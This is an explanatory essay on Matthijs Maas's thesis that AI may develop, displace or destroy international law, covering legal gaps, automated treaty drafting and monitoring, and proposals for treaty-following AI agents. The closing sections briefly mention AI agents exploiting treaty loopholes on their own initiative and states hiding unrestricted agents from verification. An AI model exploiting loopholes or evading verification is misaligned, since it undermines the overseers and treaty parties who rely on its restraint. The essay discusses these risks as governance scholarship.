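# Maas's governance disruption thesis: how AI may develop, displace or destroy international law

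## The thesis and where it came from

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses the term "governance disruption" for the ways a technology changes international law itself, through the content of its rules, how they are made and applied, and the political support for them. He developed the idea with artificial intelligence in mind, in a 2019 journal article, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Copenhagen and a book published by Oxford University Press in 2025. Maas distinguishes three effects that AI can have on international law. Development occurs when AI forces states to add or adjust rules. Displacement occurs when AI takes over legal work, or controls behaviour so directly that a rule is hardly needed. Destruction occurs when AI erodes a treaty or a whole body of law and nobody adequately replaces it.

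International law works without a world government. States make many of its rules by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Other rules come from custom, which is general practice that states follow because they consider it a legal duty. Governments apply most of this law themselves, through their foreign ministries and military lawyers, and international courts can usually hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction. Enforcement is even less consistent. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, so compliance depends heavily on inspection, reciprocity, reputation and the fear of retaliation. Technology can interfere with how the law is made, applied and enforced. A new weapon may fall outside a treaty's definitions, software may do an inspector's job, and a state that gains a large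 military advantage may no longer see a reason to keep an old agreement.

Lawyers usually treat AI as something to regulate. They decide which uses of AI need rules and try to get states to agree on them. Maas accepts that this work is necessary, but in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) he also asked how AI would affect the form, function and viability of international law. For example, a well-drafted and widely signed treaty on military AI could still fail if AI changed what inspectors can verify or the reasons powerful states had for signing.

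The 2019 article describes two routes by which a technology changes a legal situation. It can do so directly, by introducing new entities and behaviour that existing rules may classify badly or not at all. It can also do so indirectly, by changing incentives and values, so that a rule still fits the facts but states have less (or more) reason to follow it. Submarines, for example, did not fit early treaties on naval warfare, which forbade ships to fire on civilian vessels without warning and obliged them to rescue survivors. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, Liu, Maas and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020) that these duties presupposed surface ships with room for the people they rescued, and that state practice left the treaties behind as what Crootof calls "jurisprudential space junk". Both routes seem to have been involved, since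 a submarine was a new kind of vessel and its commander also had a strong reason not to surface and give a warning.

Maas also expected AI to disrupt global affairs within a decade. He thought that developing international law could in principle deal with many of the resulting legal problems, but in practice he expected AI to be destructive to key areas of it, because the gaps would be hard to patch and AI's strategic advantages would weaken powerful states' reasons to comply. He rated the prospects of an automated international law as slim. The thesis therefore combines a classification of effects with a prediction about which will matter most, and a reader can accept the classification without the prediction.

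### Development, displacement and destruction

The fullest definitions come from the 2020 article by six authors connected with a Copenhagen research group on AI and legal disruption. Its subject is wider than Maas's, since it uses "legal disruption" for what a technology does to any legal system, domestic or international.

In their account, development is change from within the existing legal order. Lawmakers or judges add a rule, clarify one or change its scope, but keep the law's aims. The milder form of displacement is automation, in which AI helps to produce, adjudicate or enforce rules that remain in force. The stronger form is replacement, in which the authorities stop relying on rules that people can read and choose to obey, and instead shape the environment so that the unwanted act becomes impossible or never comes to mind. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit makes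 the limit almost unnecessary.

Destruction means that attempts to regulate keep failing, or that the conditions supporting the legal order deteriorate. It too has a softer and a harder form. In erosion, the softer form, regulators see that a framework needs repair but cannot repair it, for practical or political reasons. In decline, the harder form, which is presented as rarer and more speculative, technology gives people so many ways to evade or defy the law that the rule of law itself weakens.

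Liu and colleagues mainly distinguish development, which recommits a society to its existing way of regulating, from displacement and destruction, which depart from it. Automation, which they count as displacement, is an awkward fit, because a traffic law that cameras enforce is still a traffic law and may well be a stronger one. They themselves describe automation as only an incomplete form of displacement.

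Liu and colleagues use drones as an example of all three effects at once. Drones require legal development because someone has to decide who is liable for a crash, what drone cameras may record and where drones may not fly. They also make displacement possible by strengthening police surveillance, and destruction possible by helping gangs smuggle drugs past the usual controls. Liu and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how the three effects interact, or whether they amplify or cancel one another.

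Much of the difference between development and destruction depends on how events turn out, so an observer in the middle of them may be unable to tell which is under way. In the drone example, liability rules concern the content of the law, police surveillance concerns the means of carrying it out, and smuggling seems to concern whether it holds at all. But a gang that flies drugs over a border breaks a law that still stands, and one successful flight does not destroy it. The article also lists laws that have become too expensive to enforce among the problems that call for development. If lawmakers respond to the smugglers by requiring manufacturers to block flights near borders, and this works, the episode ends as development. It becomes destruction only if such responses keep failing.

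Surveillance can also lead to the development of new law. The article notes that wiretapping, fingerprint analysis and DNA tests began as new tools for the authorities and then prompted new law about their use, and that police drones could easily follow the same course. Liu and colleagues present the three pathways as ideal types, or simplified models, and say that little prevents a single response from combining them. They also allow for a default outcome in which the law stays as it was, although they doubt that this outcome can last where the disruption is real.

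The scheme seems a reasonable way to sort effects. It is a weaker basis for prediction, because nearly any legal reaction to a technology, including none, fits somewhere in it. The drone example is also mostly about domestic law, with its police and borders. International law has inspectors and treaty bodies instead of a police force, and far less power to impose a repair.

### The older work behind the thesis

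Maas assembled the framework from earlier scholarship on law and technology, including articles by Colin Picker, Lyria Bennett Moses and Roger Brownsword. These articles are among the sources listed in the notes on Digital Podcast for an interview he gave as a doctoral researcher.

Picker's 2001 article, "A View from 40,000 Feet", supplies the historical side of the thesis, the idea that technology has always shaped international law like an invisible hand. That history includes false alarms. Liu and colleagues cite Picker on the treaty on the centre of the earth that legal scholars proposed in the 1960s, and on the deep-sea mining provisions in the 1982 Law of the Sea convention. In the 1970s, others wanted to regulate weather control. But states have also acted early and well, as with the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers. The record gives some support to the view that technology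 changes international law, but less to the idea that anyone can predict which technology will do so.

Maas took his analysis of how law falls out of step with technology from Bennett Moses. She asks how law should relate to the activities, entities and relationships that a new technology makes possible, and Maas's direct route follows her wording closely. He also adopted her four kinds of legal problem: gaps, uncertainty, rules with the wrong scope, and obsolescence. Bennett Moses cautions that new technology does not always cause such problems. For example, traffic rules still applied to cars with electric windows, and nobody wrote an article asking for the law to be clarified.

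The idea of displacement owes most to Brownsword, who wrote in 2015 about a possible move "from law to technological management". He imagined three generations of regulators. The first only tells people what they ought to do, the second also uses design to encourage compliance, and the third builds compliance into the surroundings, often bypassing human choice. Brownsword builds on Lawrence Lessig's argument from the late 1990s that law is one of four forces that regulate behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and architecture (which for Lessig includes computer code). If so, it makes sense to ask whether another of these forces could replace law.

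Destruction does not seem to have a single source of this kind. Liu and colleagues draw the idea from several, including work on weapons that are hard to regulate and David Collingridge's observation that by the time people understand a technology's harms, it is often too embedded to control.

### From a seminar talk to a book

Maas (2018) used the phrase "development, displacement or destruction" before the article appeared, in the title of *International Law Does Not Compute(?)*, a talk at Aarhus University that December. The article, which dropped the question mark from the title, came out the following summer in *Volume 20(1)* of the Melbourne Journal of International Law (2019), in a group of papers on law and technology.

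The joint article of 2020 adopted the three effects and added an explanation of what triggers them. Liu and colleagues objected to treating each AI problem separately, and deepfakes were one of their main examples. In 2019 Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography, and California and China also passed bans. Liu and colleagues thought such narrow laws might miss a larger danger, that people would stop believing any recording. Technical fixes also became outdated quickly. Early detectors looked for faces that didn't blink, but within months newer deepfakes included blinking.

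The alternative model begins with the "disruptive moment", when people within the legal system perceive that AI's arrival in society has created a legal problem. The article explains these moments using the concept of affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities of action that an environment offers an animal. A possible use of a technology may go unrealised because the technology doesn't exist yet, because people haven't noticed the use, or because they have noticed it but consider it wrong or dangerous. A disruptive moment can follow each time one of these obstacles is removed, so a single invention may unsettle the law several times over many years. The article illustrates the last obstacle with a 2019 proposal to connect AI to the United States' nuclear forces, which still faced serious concerns.

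Disruption in this model also has two sources. It is intrinsic when the legal system encourages the technology, as when police adopt facial recognition to enforce criminal law and the practice then undermines other legal norms. It is extrinsic when the technology is developed for other reasons. Driverless cars, for example, aren't developed to improve compliance with the highway code, but the code has to adapt to them. In the model, displacement often starts from intrinsic disruption and destruction mostly from extrinsic disruption, though both patterns can have exceptions.

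General theories of this sort face an old objection. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the study of cyberlaw as "the law of the horse", arguing that many legal disputes involve horses, but lawyers learn more by studying general rules than by collecting horse cases. Lessig replied that lawyers could learn something general from cyberspace, namely the limits of law as a regulator. Liu and colleagues side with Lessig. They also take up a later dispute about robots, in which Ryan Calo looked for the technology's essential qualities and Jack Balkin answered that lawyers should ask which features of social life it makes newly prominent. Liu and colleagues prefer Balkin's approach because the uses of a technology change, but complain that it offers no way to rank problems by severity.

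Their own model only partly fills that gap. It sets a high bar by counting only uses of AI that upset core legal presumptions or the functioning of the legal system. But they concede that "disruptive" cannot be defined precisely, and that disruption may build up slowly rather than happen at a single moment. Because the model starts from what lawyers and officials perceive, an imagined threat can look much like a real one for some time.

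Maas returned to international law in his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, which he submitted in September 2020 and defended in April 2021. There he calls the idea governance disruption and uses it as one of three lenses, alongside sociotechnical change and regime complexity. In a later note on the dissertation, he described the disruption lens as dealing with the use of AI within international law to support or contest the making, monitoring and enforcement of treaties. His March 2021 paper, *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, also concentrates on automation. This focus puts more emphasis on displacement, whose prospects he had earlier called slim. He may not have changed his mind, since his 2019 article had already acknowledged that AI might help with compliance.

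The book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, keeps the three lenses and gives each a chapter. The first, sociotechnical change, focuses on what people and institutions can newly do with the machine rather than on the machine itself. The second, governance disruption, is the subject of chapter 5 and concerns the legal tools themselves. The third, regime complexity, is the condition in which several institutions with overlapping tasks govern one issue and none stands clearly above the rest. *OUP Book*, the abstract on the website of LawAI, the research institute where Maas works, concludes that many approaches to governing AI will prove too static unless they adapt to all three kinds of change.

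*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) reports that chapter 5 of the book calls a technology disruptive when it goes beyond creating new borderline cases and undermines the substance of law, the processes of making and applying it, or the political foundations of its legitimacy. The book retains the three effects from 2019. Rayón-Viña also reports that disruption in governance appears earlier in the book as one of six types of problem that can justify regulating AI, alongside security threats and ethical challenges. The thesis thus returns to the view it first criticised, because AI's effect on law is now itself a reason to treat AI as a target for regulation.

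Other scholars have so far made only modest use of the framework. The 2020 article is the most substantial application, but Maas is one of its authors. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) use one part of it, the point that states can develop the law by reinterpreting old rules to cover AI or by creating a new framework through custom or treaty. They also name Maas among the few who studied the global governance of AI early on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the book among its references, but that alone is little evidence of influence. The book's reviewers engage with the thesis more directly. Rayón-Viña discusses the three effects and finds the diagnosis clear, but has reservations about its treatment of power. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) praises Maas for not overstating the case for disruption, which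 is somewhat surprising given his 2019 forecast.

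## How AI forces international law to develop

Law has to develop when its rules no longer match the facts. In 2019 Maas sorted these mismatches into four kinds of legal problem taken from Bennett Moses, and Liu and colleagues worked through the same list with examples the following year. Depending on the kind of problem, states may have to write a new rule, clarify an existing one, change what it covers, or replace a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

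### Gaps, uncertainty and wrong scope

A legal gap opens when technology allows conduct that no existing regime covers. Military AI that tracks a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers is one example. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on these weapons being hard to find, because a state that expects to lose them in a surprise attack cannot credibly threaten to retaliate. Liu and colleagues think such tracking might require an entirely new treaty or institution, as might facial recognition that could make worldwide surveillance possible. Better data analysis may therefore open a more serious gap than a very new machine does. Fully autonomous weapons seem a more dramatic invention, but Liu and colleagues think states could plausibly regulate them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which the parties can add protocols.

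Uncertainty arises when rules exist but lawyers can't tell how to classify something new under them. Perhaps no category fits, or several fit but carry conflicting rules, or the technology blurs the category itself. Autonomous weapons blur the distinction that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, draws between weapons and the people who use them. Lawyers ask whether a weapon can be aimed at military targets. They ask whether a soldier obeyed the law and who gave the orders. A machine that chooses its own targets resembles both a weapon and its user, so it is unclear which questions apply and who is responsible for its mistakes. Cryptocurrencies, by contrast, fit several categories at once. Hopster and Maas (2023) note in *The technology triad* that different regulators have treated them as currencies, securities and commodities.

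A rule has the wrong scope when it covers too much or too little for its purpose. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern and others have argued that loopholes in US law allow someone to set up a limited liability company and, through its operating agreement, place it under an AI system's control. The system would then in effect have a company's legal personality, although no legislature had decided to grant it. Thomas Burri argued that if such an entity were established in one EU country, the internal market's rule of mutual recognition would oblige every other member state to recognise its personhood. Liu and colleagues note that some scholars doubt the courts would accept this arrangement. Liu and colleagues also give examples of rules that cover too little, such as privacy laws that may not extend to an incriminating deepfake.

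### Three causes of obsolescence

Obsolescence, the last of the four problems, has three causes. The simplest is that the regulated behaviour disappears. If machines largely replaced human soldiers on the battlefield, armies would capture few people, and the rules on the treatment of prisoners of war would rarely apply. This seems to require both sides to automate, since an army of machines could still capture human opponents, and Liu and colleagues present it as an extreme extrapolation. They expect such cases to be rare, because technology adds new behaviour more often than it eliminates old behaviour. Unused rules also do little harm, although a judge may draw a misleading analogy from one.

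A law can also become obsolete when an assumption that justified it no longer holds. For example, the right to work, which appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's covenant on economic and social rights, arguably assumes that societies will continue to need much of the population to work and be able to provide the jobs. If AI made many people permanently unemployable, the right would remain in the treaties without serving its purpose, and much of the regime that the International Labour Organization has built would be affected. This is harder to repair than a loophole, because states would first have to agree on what the right was for. Liu and colleagues suggest law that secures other forms of meaning and productivity, which would be difficult to achieve by amending a treaty.

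Finally, the law may need to change because a rule that is still justified and widely broken has become too difficult to enforce. Deepfakes could have this effect on international human rights investigations by making video evidence harder to trust, and the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks to their perpetrators already hinders attempts to regulate them. One response is to restrict the technology, as the New York police tried to do in 2019 when they demanded that Google stop users of its navigation app Waze from posting the locations of drink-driving checkpoints. Liu and colleagues doubt that outright bans will often be practical for AI, because it has too many legitimate uses. They expect lawmakers to steer its design instead, as the US government did when digital telephone networks made wiretapping harder. It required companies to choose network designs that allowed wiretapping. This kind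 of development comes close to displacement, since the new rule works mainly through engineering.

### Crootof's typology for new weapons

Crootof, whose work on submarines Maas also used, offers a different typology. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, a new weapon can expose existing ambiguities in the law, introduce new uncertainties, undermine foundational assumptions, fall into overlapping categories, or significantly change how law is made and used. They loosely match the first four to their own list and treat the fifth as displacement.

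The match is loose. Undermined assumptions correspond to obsolescence, but ambiguities, new uncertainties and overlapping categories all seem to be kinds of uncertainty, and nothing in Crootof's list is plainly a gap. This may be because she writes about the law of armed conflict. Lawyers apply its general rules to any weapon, so a new one rarely falls outside the law altogether. Her typology is more precise in one respect, because it separates old ambiguities from new ones. An old ambiguity would need clarifying even if states gave up the weapon that exposed it.

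### Why a legal remedy may not be a political one

Maas concedes in *International Law Does Not Compute* that development could work in principle, because all four problems have familiar remedies. These remedies do not require a new kind of international law. Lawmakers and courts can write rules for a new activity, clarify a definition, close a loophole, or repeal and replace a rule that has stopped working. States can also make an existing treaty cover AI more clearly through explanatory memoranda, treaty reservations and resolutions by treaty bodies, according to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from LawAI.

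Nearly all of it requires states to agree, however, since no parliament can impose a treaty on unwilling states. In the submarine example, lawyers could draft a ban on tracking systems without much conceptual difficulty. But the states closest to building one would have to give up a military advantage and trust their rivals to do the same, even though the software is easy to hide. Liu and colleagues therefore treat political viability as a separate question from whether the law could develop, and the same distinction helps explain Maas's pessimism in 2019.

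Maas has since put more weight on the possibility of political change. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he responds to doubts about the state of multilateral cooperation by pointing out that the conditions for governing technology have often shifted suddenly and can do so again. He adds that a regime can work without being a worldwide treaty. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks failure is certain, but it gives little help in predicting when conditions will shift.

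Successful development can also create problems. Rules for separate uses of AI may drift apart and add to the fragmentation of international law. A treaty written early may focus states on the dangers its drafters foresaw and make later adjustment harder. Liu and colleagues also suggest that deciding who is liable for an AI system could reopen settled ideas about human responsibility. Rayón-Viña sees a related difficulty in the 2025 book's approach, since a law that avoids naming particular technologies will last longer but may be too broad to work well, and courts need enough procedural precision to apply it consistently. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 shows the danger of breadth. Simon Chesterman points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that, under a literal reading of the act, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

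### The objection that existing law mostly suffices

Many international lawyers think international law needs much less repair than this list of problems implies. *International AI Institutions* describes their position that much of international law consists of broad principles that do not depend on any technology, so AI already falls under human rights law, humanitarian law and the rules on state responsibility. In their view, states only need to acknowledge this and clarify the details. Liu and colleagues themselves cite Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that existing regimes might well accommodate many of AI's challenges.

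Experience with cyber operations is some of the better evidence for this position. The legal scholar Ebrahim Afsah reviews it in a chapter of *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict* (2022), edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues. He writes that lawyers were confused at first but then found traditional concepts quite adequate for attacks over computer networks. He relies partly on Yoram Dinstein, who compares cyber warfare with the submarine. When submarines appeared in the First World War, there were urgent calls for new law, but states eventually only restated that submarines too must obey the existing rules. Dinstein expected a convention on cyber warfare to be equally bland.

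Crootof uses the same submarine rules as an example of law that no longer matched state practice. The two readings are compatible, and together they weaken the objection. States could answer the legal question by restating the old rules, and submarine commanders could still ignore them. Existing law may therefore be sufficient to answer the question but not to change what anyone does.

Afsah's own account also limits the comparison with cyberspace. He suggests that lawyers may have found cyber operations manageable because they could picture cyberspace as a place and apply concepts they already had for places. But he distinguishes AI from cyberspace because networks transmit data, while AI interprets it and can make decisions. If lawyers managed cyber operations largely because they could picture a place, their success is less reassuring about AI. Afsah thinks states are unlikely to give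 up AI's advantages by treaty, and he doesn't conclude that they should negotiate new conventions. He sees law's role more in guiding decisions and assigning responsibility for oversight.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a gap. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, states that no binding international law governs the use of autonomous weapons, but also that weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan violate Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to law written specifically for autonomous weapons. Defenders of existing law would agree that no such treaty exists but deny that this leaves a gap.

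Chesterman takes a middle position. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended, so lawmakers must amend these rules before autonomous ships and cars can operate freely. He thinks such amendments fall well short of a complete overhaul of governance, and that existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and unsafe products if governments apply it. But he thinks governance lacks red lines for AI that people could not control or contain, and he wants minimum transparency rules so that an AI system's actions remain attributable to a person, company or state.

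Maas's book is closer to this position than his 2019 forecast might suggest. Chesterman reports that Maas accepts that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities already within traditional jurisdictions, whereas space travel and the early internet opened up unfamiliar territory. According to Rayón-Viña, Maas still argues that AI creates loopholes and grey areas that force the law to evolve. These views are compatible because an activity can fall within a jurisdiction whose rules classify it badly. Together, they suggest that uncertainty and wrong scope are the normal problems and that true gaps are the exception.

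### When the values behind a rule change

The four-part list mostly takes the purpose of a law as given. For example, a lawyer can't say that a rule covers too much without knowing what it was meant to cover. Hopster and Maas deal with the harder case in which technology changes the values people use to judge the law.

They distinguish first-order problems, which existing norms can resolve, from second-order disruptions, which call the norms themselves into question. Autonomous weapons can raise both. How existing standards of conduct in war apply to these weapons is a first-order problem. But some philosophers argue that the weapons leave nobody responsible for their actions, so the idea of just conduct in war no longer applies. That argument raises a second-order disruption, because restating the existing rules would not answer it.

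Hopster and Maas criticize scholars for studying technology's relationship with ethics separately from its relationship with law. Their "technology triad" treats values, technology and regulation as continually shaping one another. On this view, a regulatory gap can appear because people have come to care about something new, even if the technology has not changed, and a law that fills the gap can in turn change what people care about. Their historical case is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Digital markets had put the value of privacy under pressure, and Hopster and Maas argue that adopting the law redirected how that value developed.

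The example is plausible, but the law's influence is hard to isolate because the public concern that helped produce the GDPR may also have changed attitudes to privacy directly. If values shift differently in different countries, states may disagree about whether international law has a gap, let alone how to fill it.

### The law that states have made by 2026

States have adopted many documents on AI, but few of them are binding. Chesterman notes that Maas accepts that the great majority of new global norms are not binding. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (2021) is voluntary. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to keeping their digital legislation consistent with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Participation is also uneven. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all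 seven of the most important initiatives, while at least a hundred states had joined none.

The main treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. States concluded it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It aims to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Of the four problems, it therefore mainly addresses uncertainty, by confirming that commitments made before modern AI still apply when a government uses an algorithm. It may also correct some problems of scope if the parties adjust their domestic laws. It excludes national defence, so it does not close the gap in the submarine example, and it does little about obsolescence. This is close to what Dinstein predicted for cyber warfare, although confirming that a right applies can matter a good deal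 to someone relying on it in court.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by creating new rules instead of applying or stretching old ones. Hopster and Maas use the draft Act as their example of a legal system doing this. But the Act is the law of one regional bloc, and its history shows how hard it is to write rules for a changing technology. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for generative AI in a hurry.

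This record fits the milder version of Maas's argument. AI has prompted international law to develop, mostly by extending principles that states already accepted and much less by restraining new military capabilities. Modest commitments can still grow into stronger ones. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew in the twentieth century largely because states deliberately started with undemanding commitments that many could join. He also warns that building norms gradually takes time, and there may be little of it in the case of AI.

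## How AI could displace the work of international law

Once states have agreed to develop the law, people still have to draft it, interpret it, check that governments obey it and settle disputes. In the March 2021 paper, Maas describes three ways AI might displace this work: by automating rule creation and arbitration, by automating monitoring and enforcement, and by replacing law with technical control of behaviour.

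Displacement begins when states or courts let a machine's output settle a question that a person or government used to decide. Much of what people call legal automation is assistance instead. A diplomat who asks a program for a first draft and then rewrites it is still making the rule. The two can be hard to tell apart, since an official who approves every draft without reading it has in effect handed over the decision.

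### Making rules and deciding disputes

On the first route, software would draft treaties, work out what customary law requires, or decide cases. Some of the most advanced work on drafting concerns investment treaties, in which states promise to protect each other's investors. *Making the Legal World* (Van den Hoven 2022) describes how Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy generated such treaties with recurrent neural networks, an early kind of language model. States rarely write these treaties from scratch, so the wording is fairly standard. As a test, they had their program predict a "consensus treaty" between the United States and China, whose negotiations had stalled. American treaties tend to be more detailed and protect investors more, while China has tried to preserve its freedom to regulate. The predicted text fell between the two countries' past practice.

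A draft like this could spare negotiators the opening argument over whose template to use, but it doesn't replace them, because both governments must still consent and their old treaties are an imperfect guide to what they want now. Domestic lawmakers face a lower barrier, since a city council can adopt a machine's text by majority vote. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a Brazilian city that used ChatGPT to write a law on water meters in 2023, and a plan by the United Arab Emirates to use AI for national legislation.

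Customary law offers more room for displacement because states don't have to sign it. A court looking for a customary rule can't realistically examine the conduct and legal views of almost 200 states, so it relies on a selection of them. Stefan Talmon has warned that the International Court of Justice could pick the practice that supports a rule it already had in mind. Tamar Megiddo argues that software could search far more material and reduce the bias towards rich, English-speaking countries, although she expects smaller and poorer states to remain underrepresented.

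Van den Hoven points out that more data would not remove the main difficulty. The UN's International Law Commission says that state practice must be "sufficiently widespread", but adds in its commentary that how much is sufficient varies from case to case. A programmer would have to set a threshold that lawyers have left open, and if courts relied on the result, the programmer would in effect have made part of the law. Researchers have so far been more cautious. Elliott Ash and Omri Marian used language analysis on a large set of bilateral treaties to study tax rules, but did not conclude that a customary law of taxation exists.

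An automated arbitrator would read both sides' submissions, establish the facts and issue an award. Commercial arbitration is the easier setting, since companies can agree by contract how to settle their disputes, and many of those disputes resemble one another. Disputes between states are rarer, so there are fewer decisions to learn from, and the important facts may be secret. The losing government also has to accept the result, and a suspected flaw in the software would give it an excuse to reject it. Success in commercial cases would therefore be weak evidence that automated arbitration could work between states. Even in domestic courts, the uses Kolt reports are mostly assistance, with some US federal judges using AI to research case law and help draft opinions.

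### Monitoring and enforcing treaties

In the second route, software would replace inspectors and analysts, searching satellite images, sensor readings or trade records for signs that a state had broken a treaty. International organisations already use some tools like this. Van den Hoven draws on Fleur Johns's research on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's refugee agency, which shows computational tools extending the organisations' authority. Outsiders often know little about the methods, and the organisation itself may be unable to explain exactly how an algorithm works. That matters when the result affects whether a state is suspected of nuclear testing or how aid is distributed.

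Better analysis helps most with evidence that states already expose, such as anything visible from space. It helps less when someone has to look inside a weapons factory or a data centre, because the access that would prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. This is often called the transparency-security trade-off. A government can also feed false data to a monitoring system. If the system reports a violation, the accused state can dispute the model as well as the evidence.

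AI could also take over enforcement. Kolt considers a future in which AI agents detect and punish even the most minor offences, with tax evasion and traffic violations among the possible targets. An existing authority could collect the fines within a state, but between states even a perfect detector would lead to no penalty unless governments had agreed in advance to act on its findings, for example by automatically suspending a country's trade benefits, and then did not override it. This would be real displacement, because governments would lose the freedom to overlook a breach for diplomatic reasons, which they would probably be reluctant to give up.

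Governments have shown more interest in AI that assists their legal work than in AI that replaces their judgement. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) note in *Treaty-Following AI* that many states, including the United States, want to develop AI applications that support compliance with treaties. A government can use such tools and still make the final judgement itself.

### Replacing rules with technical control

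The third route is Brownsword's technological management, applied to states. An example might be a drone whose software prevents it from crossing a border, or an AI chip that stops working in a country under embargo. The technology would then determine whether a state complies, a choice that international law has always left to governments.

However, a state that builds its own drones can remove the restriction, so technical control would work best on countries that depend on foreign technology. An exporting state might impose it on them without negotiating a treaty. This would avoid the problem of consent but make the control less legitimate, since some states would live under limits that other states' engineers had chosen.

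### Seven effects on fragmentation

The 2021 paper connects automation to the fragmentation of international law. Maas lists ten roles that AI could play, of which the first seven concern the relations between regimes and the last three concern contestation and erosion. In one role, AI can be a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals fragmentation and shows where regimes need to be harmonised, for example when trade law treats a program as an ordinary product and arms control treats it as a weapon.

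Three roles make fragmentation worse. AI can be a "tough knot", presumably an issue that several regimes touch and none can resolve, or it can create new fault lines between regimes. It can also accelerate existing fragmentation. The other three roles are remedies. The names suggest that a shield prevents conflicts, a patch mends particular ones and a cure treats the underlying condition. Maas links acceleration and the three remedies to legal automation, and thinks even modest automation could produce them.

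One tool could play several of these roles. Ashley Deeks has proposed that governments use AI to check new treaties against their existing obligations. Suppose a government that has joined a convention requiring it to inspect risky AI systems is negotiating an investment treaty that protects foreign companies from having to disclose their source code. The software would extract the duties in both texts, match those that concern the same activity, and flag the possible conflict. If a government lawyer then added an exception for safety inspections, the tool would have served as a shield. If both treaties were already in force, it might serve as a patch by helping lawyers find a reading that satisfied both. Alschner and Skougarevskiy suggest merging thousands of bilateral treaties into one multilateral draft, which comes closer to a cure, although states would still have to sign it.

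A company that wanted to avoid inspection could run the same search to find the two clauses, then route its investment through a country that the investment treaty covers and challenge the inspection before a tribunal. If many companies did this, states might respond with complicated exceptions and side agreements, and the tool would then have sped up fragmentation. The outcome depends largely on who has the better software and lawyers. Deeks herself warns that these tools could redistribute power between states.

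Kolt expects most legal AI agents to run on a handful of underlying models, which could create a "legal monoculture" with shared biases and errors. If foreign ministries all drafted treaties with the same few models, the treaties might conflict less often, but largely because they reflected the same outlook.

### How Maas's judgement has changed

The 2021 paper asks what partial automation would do to the legal order, and ends by considering how lawyers could use the technology to make global governance more effective, resilient and legitimate. It doesn't clearly withdraw the forecast in *International Law Does Not Compute* that an automated international law had slim prospects. In a later note on the dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, Maas wrote that most of its analysis had held up and that its links to work on legal automation remained underexplored. This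 suggests growing interest in the subject more than growing confidence that automation will happen.

Around the publication of the 2025 book, Maas said, half-jokingly, that he would automate only the parts of international law that are "entirely, fully, completely uncontested and uncontroversial", or those in which neither the transparency-security trade-off nor poisoned data is a problem. That leaves a fairly small area. This is advice rather than a forecast, but it fits the earlier doubt about wholesale automation and gives more specific reasons for it.

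*Treaty-Following AI*, published three months after the book, is much more ambitious. Maas and Olasunkanmi make all its promises conditional on solving technical, legal and political problems, so it isn't a prediction either. Its greater ambition seems to come from changes in the technology. AI agents can now carry out long tasks from instructions in ordinary language, and the article treats the legal reasoning of the best ones as a reason to think they could apply a treaty, which was much harder to imagine in 2019.

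### Agents that follow treaties

The proposal adapts law-following AI, the idea of designing AI agents to obey human laws, which Cullen O'Keefe and others introduced in a 2025 law review article. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI in part as a plausibly desirable form of AI technology. A treaty-following agent would generally carry out its government's instructions but refuse actions that violated a designated treaty. For example, two rivals could agree that their agents would not attack each other's power grids. If an official then ordered such an attack, the agent would read the treaty, conclude that the order breached it and refuse.

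Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that this would overcome three obstacles to treaties on advanced AI. States might need less intrusive monitoring of how their rivals use AI, because the restraint would be built into the agents. A leading state could commit more credibly to sharing AI's benefits in the future. And agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes, either on orders or on their own initiative. The article covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. It also excludes the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties, so it doesn't support the first of the 2021 routes.

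The legal design is fairly conservative. Agents' actions would count as those of the state that deployed them, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, and the agents would not become legal persons. They could interpret a treaty using the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal. People would still make the law, but the agents would take over the decision to comply with it. The proposal combines automated enforcement with technical control while keeping a treaty that people can read.

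Verification may be the weakest point of relying on AI agents that follow treaties. A state would have to confirm that its rival's agents followed the treaty and that the rival had no unrestricted agents hidden elsewhere. Checking how an agent was built may be less intrusive than watching everything it does, but searching for hidden agents could still be intrusive. Consent is also a problem, because a government that wants to keep the option of breaking a treaty has little reason to build agents that would stop it.

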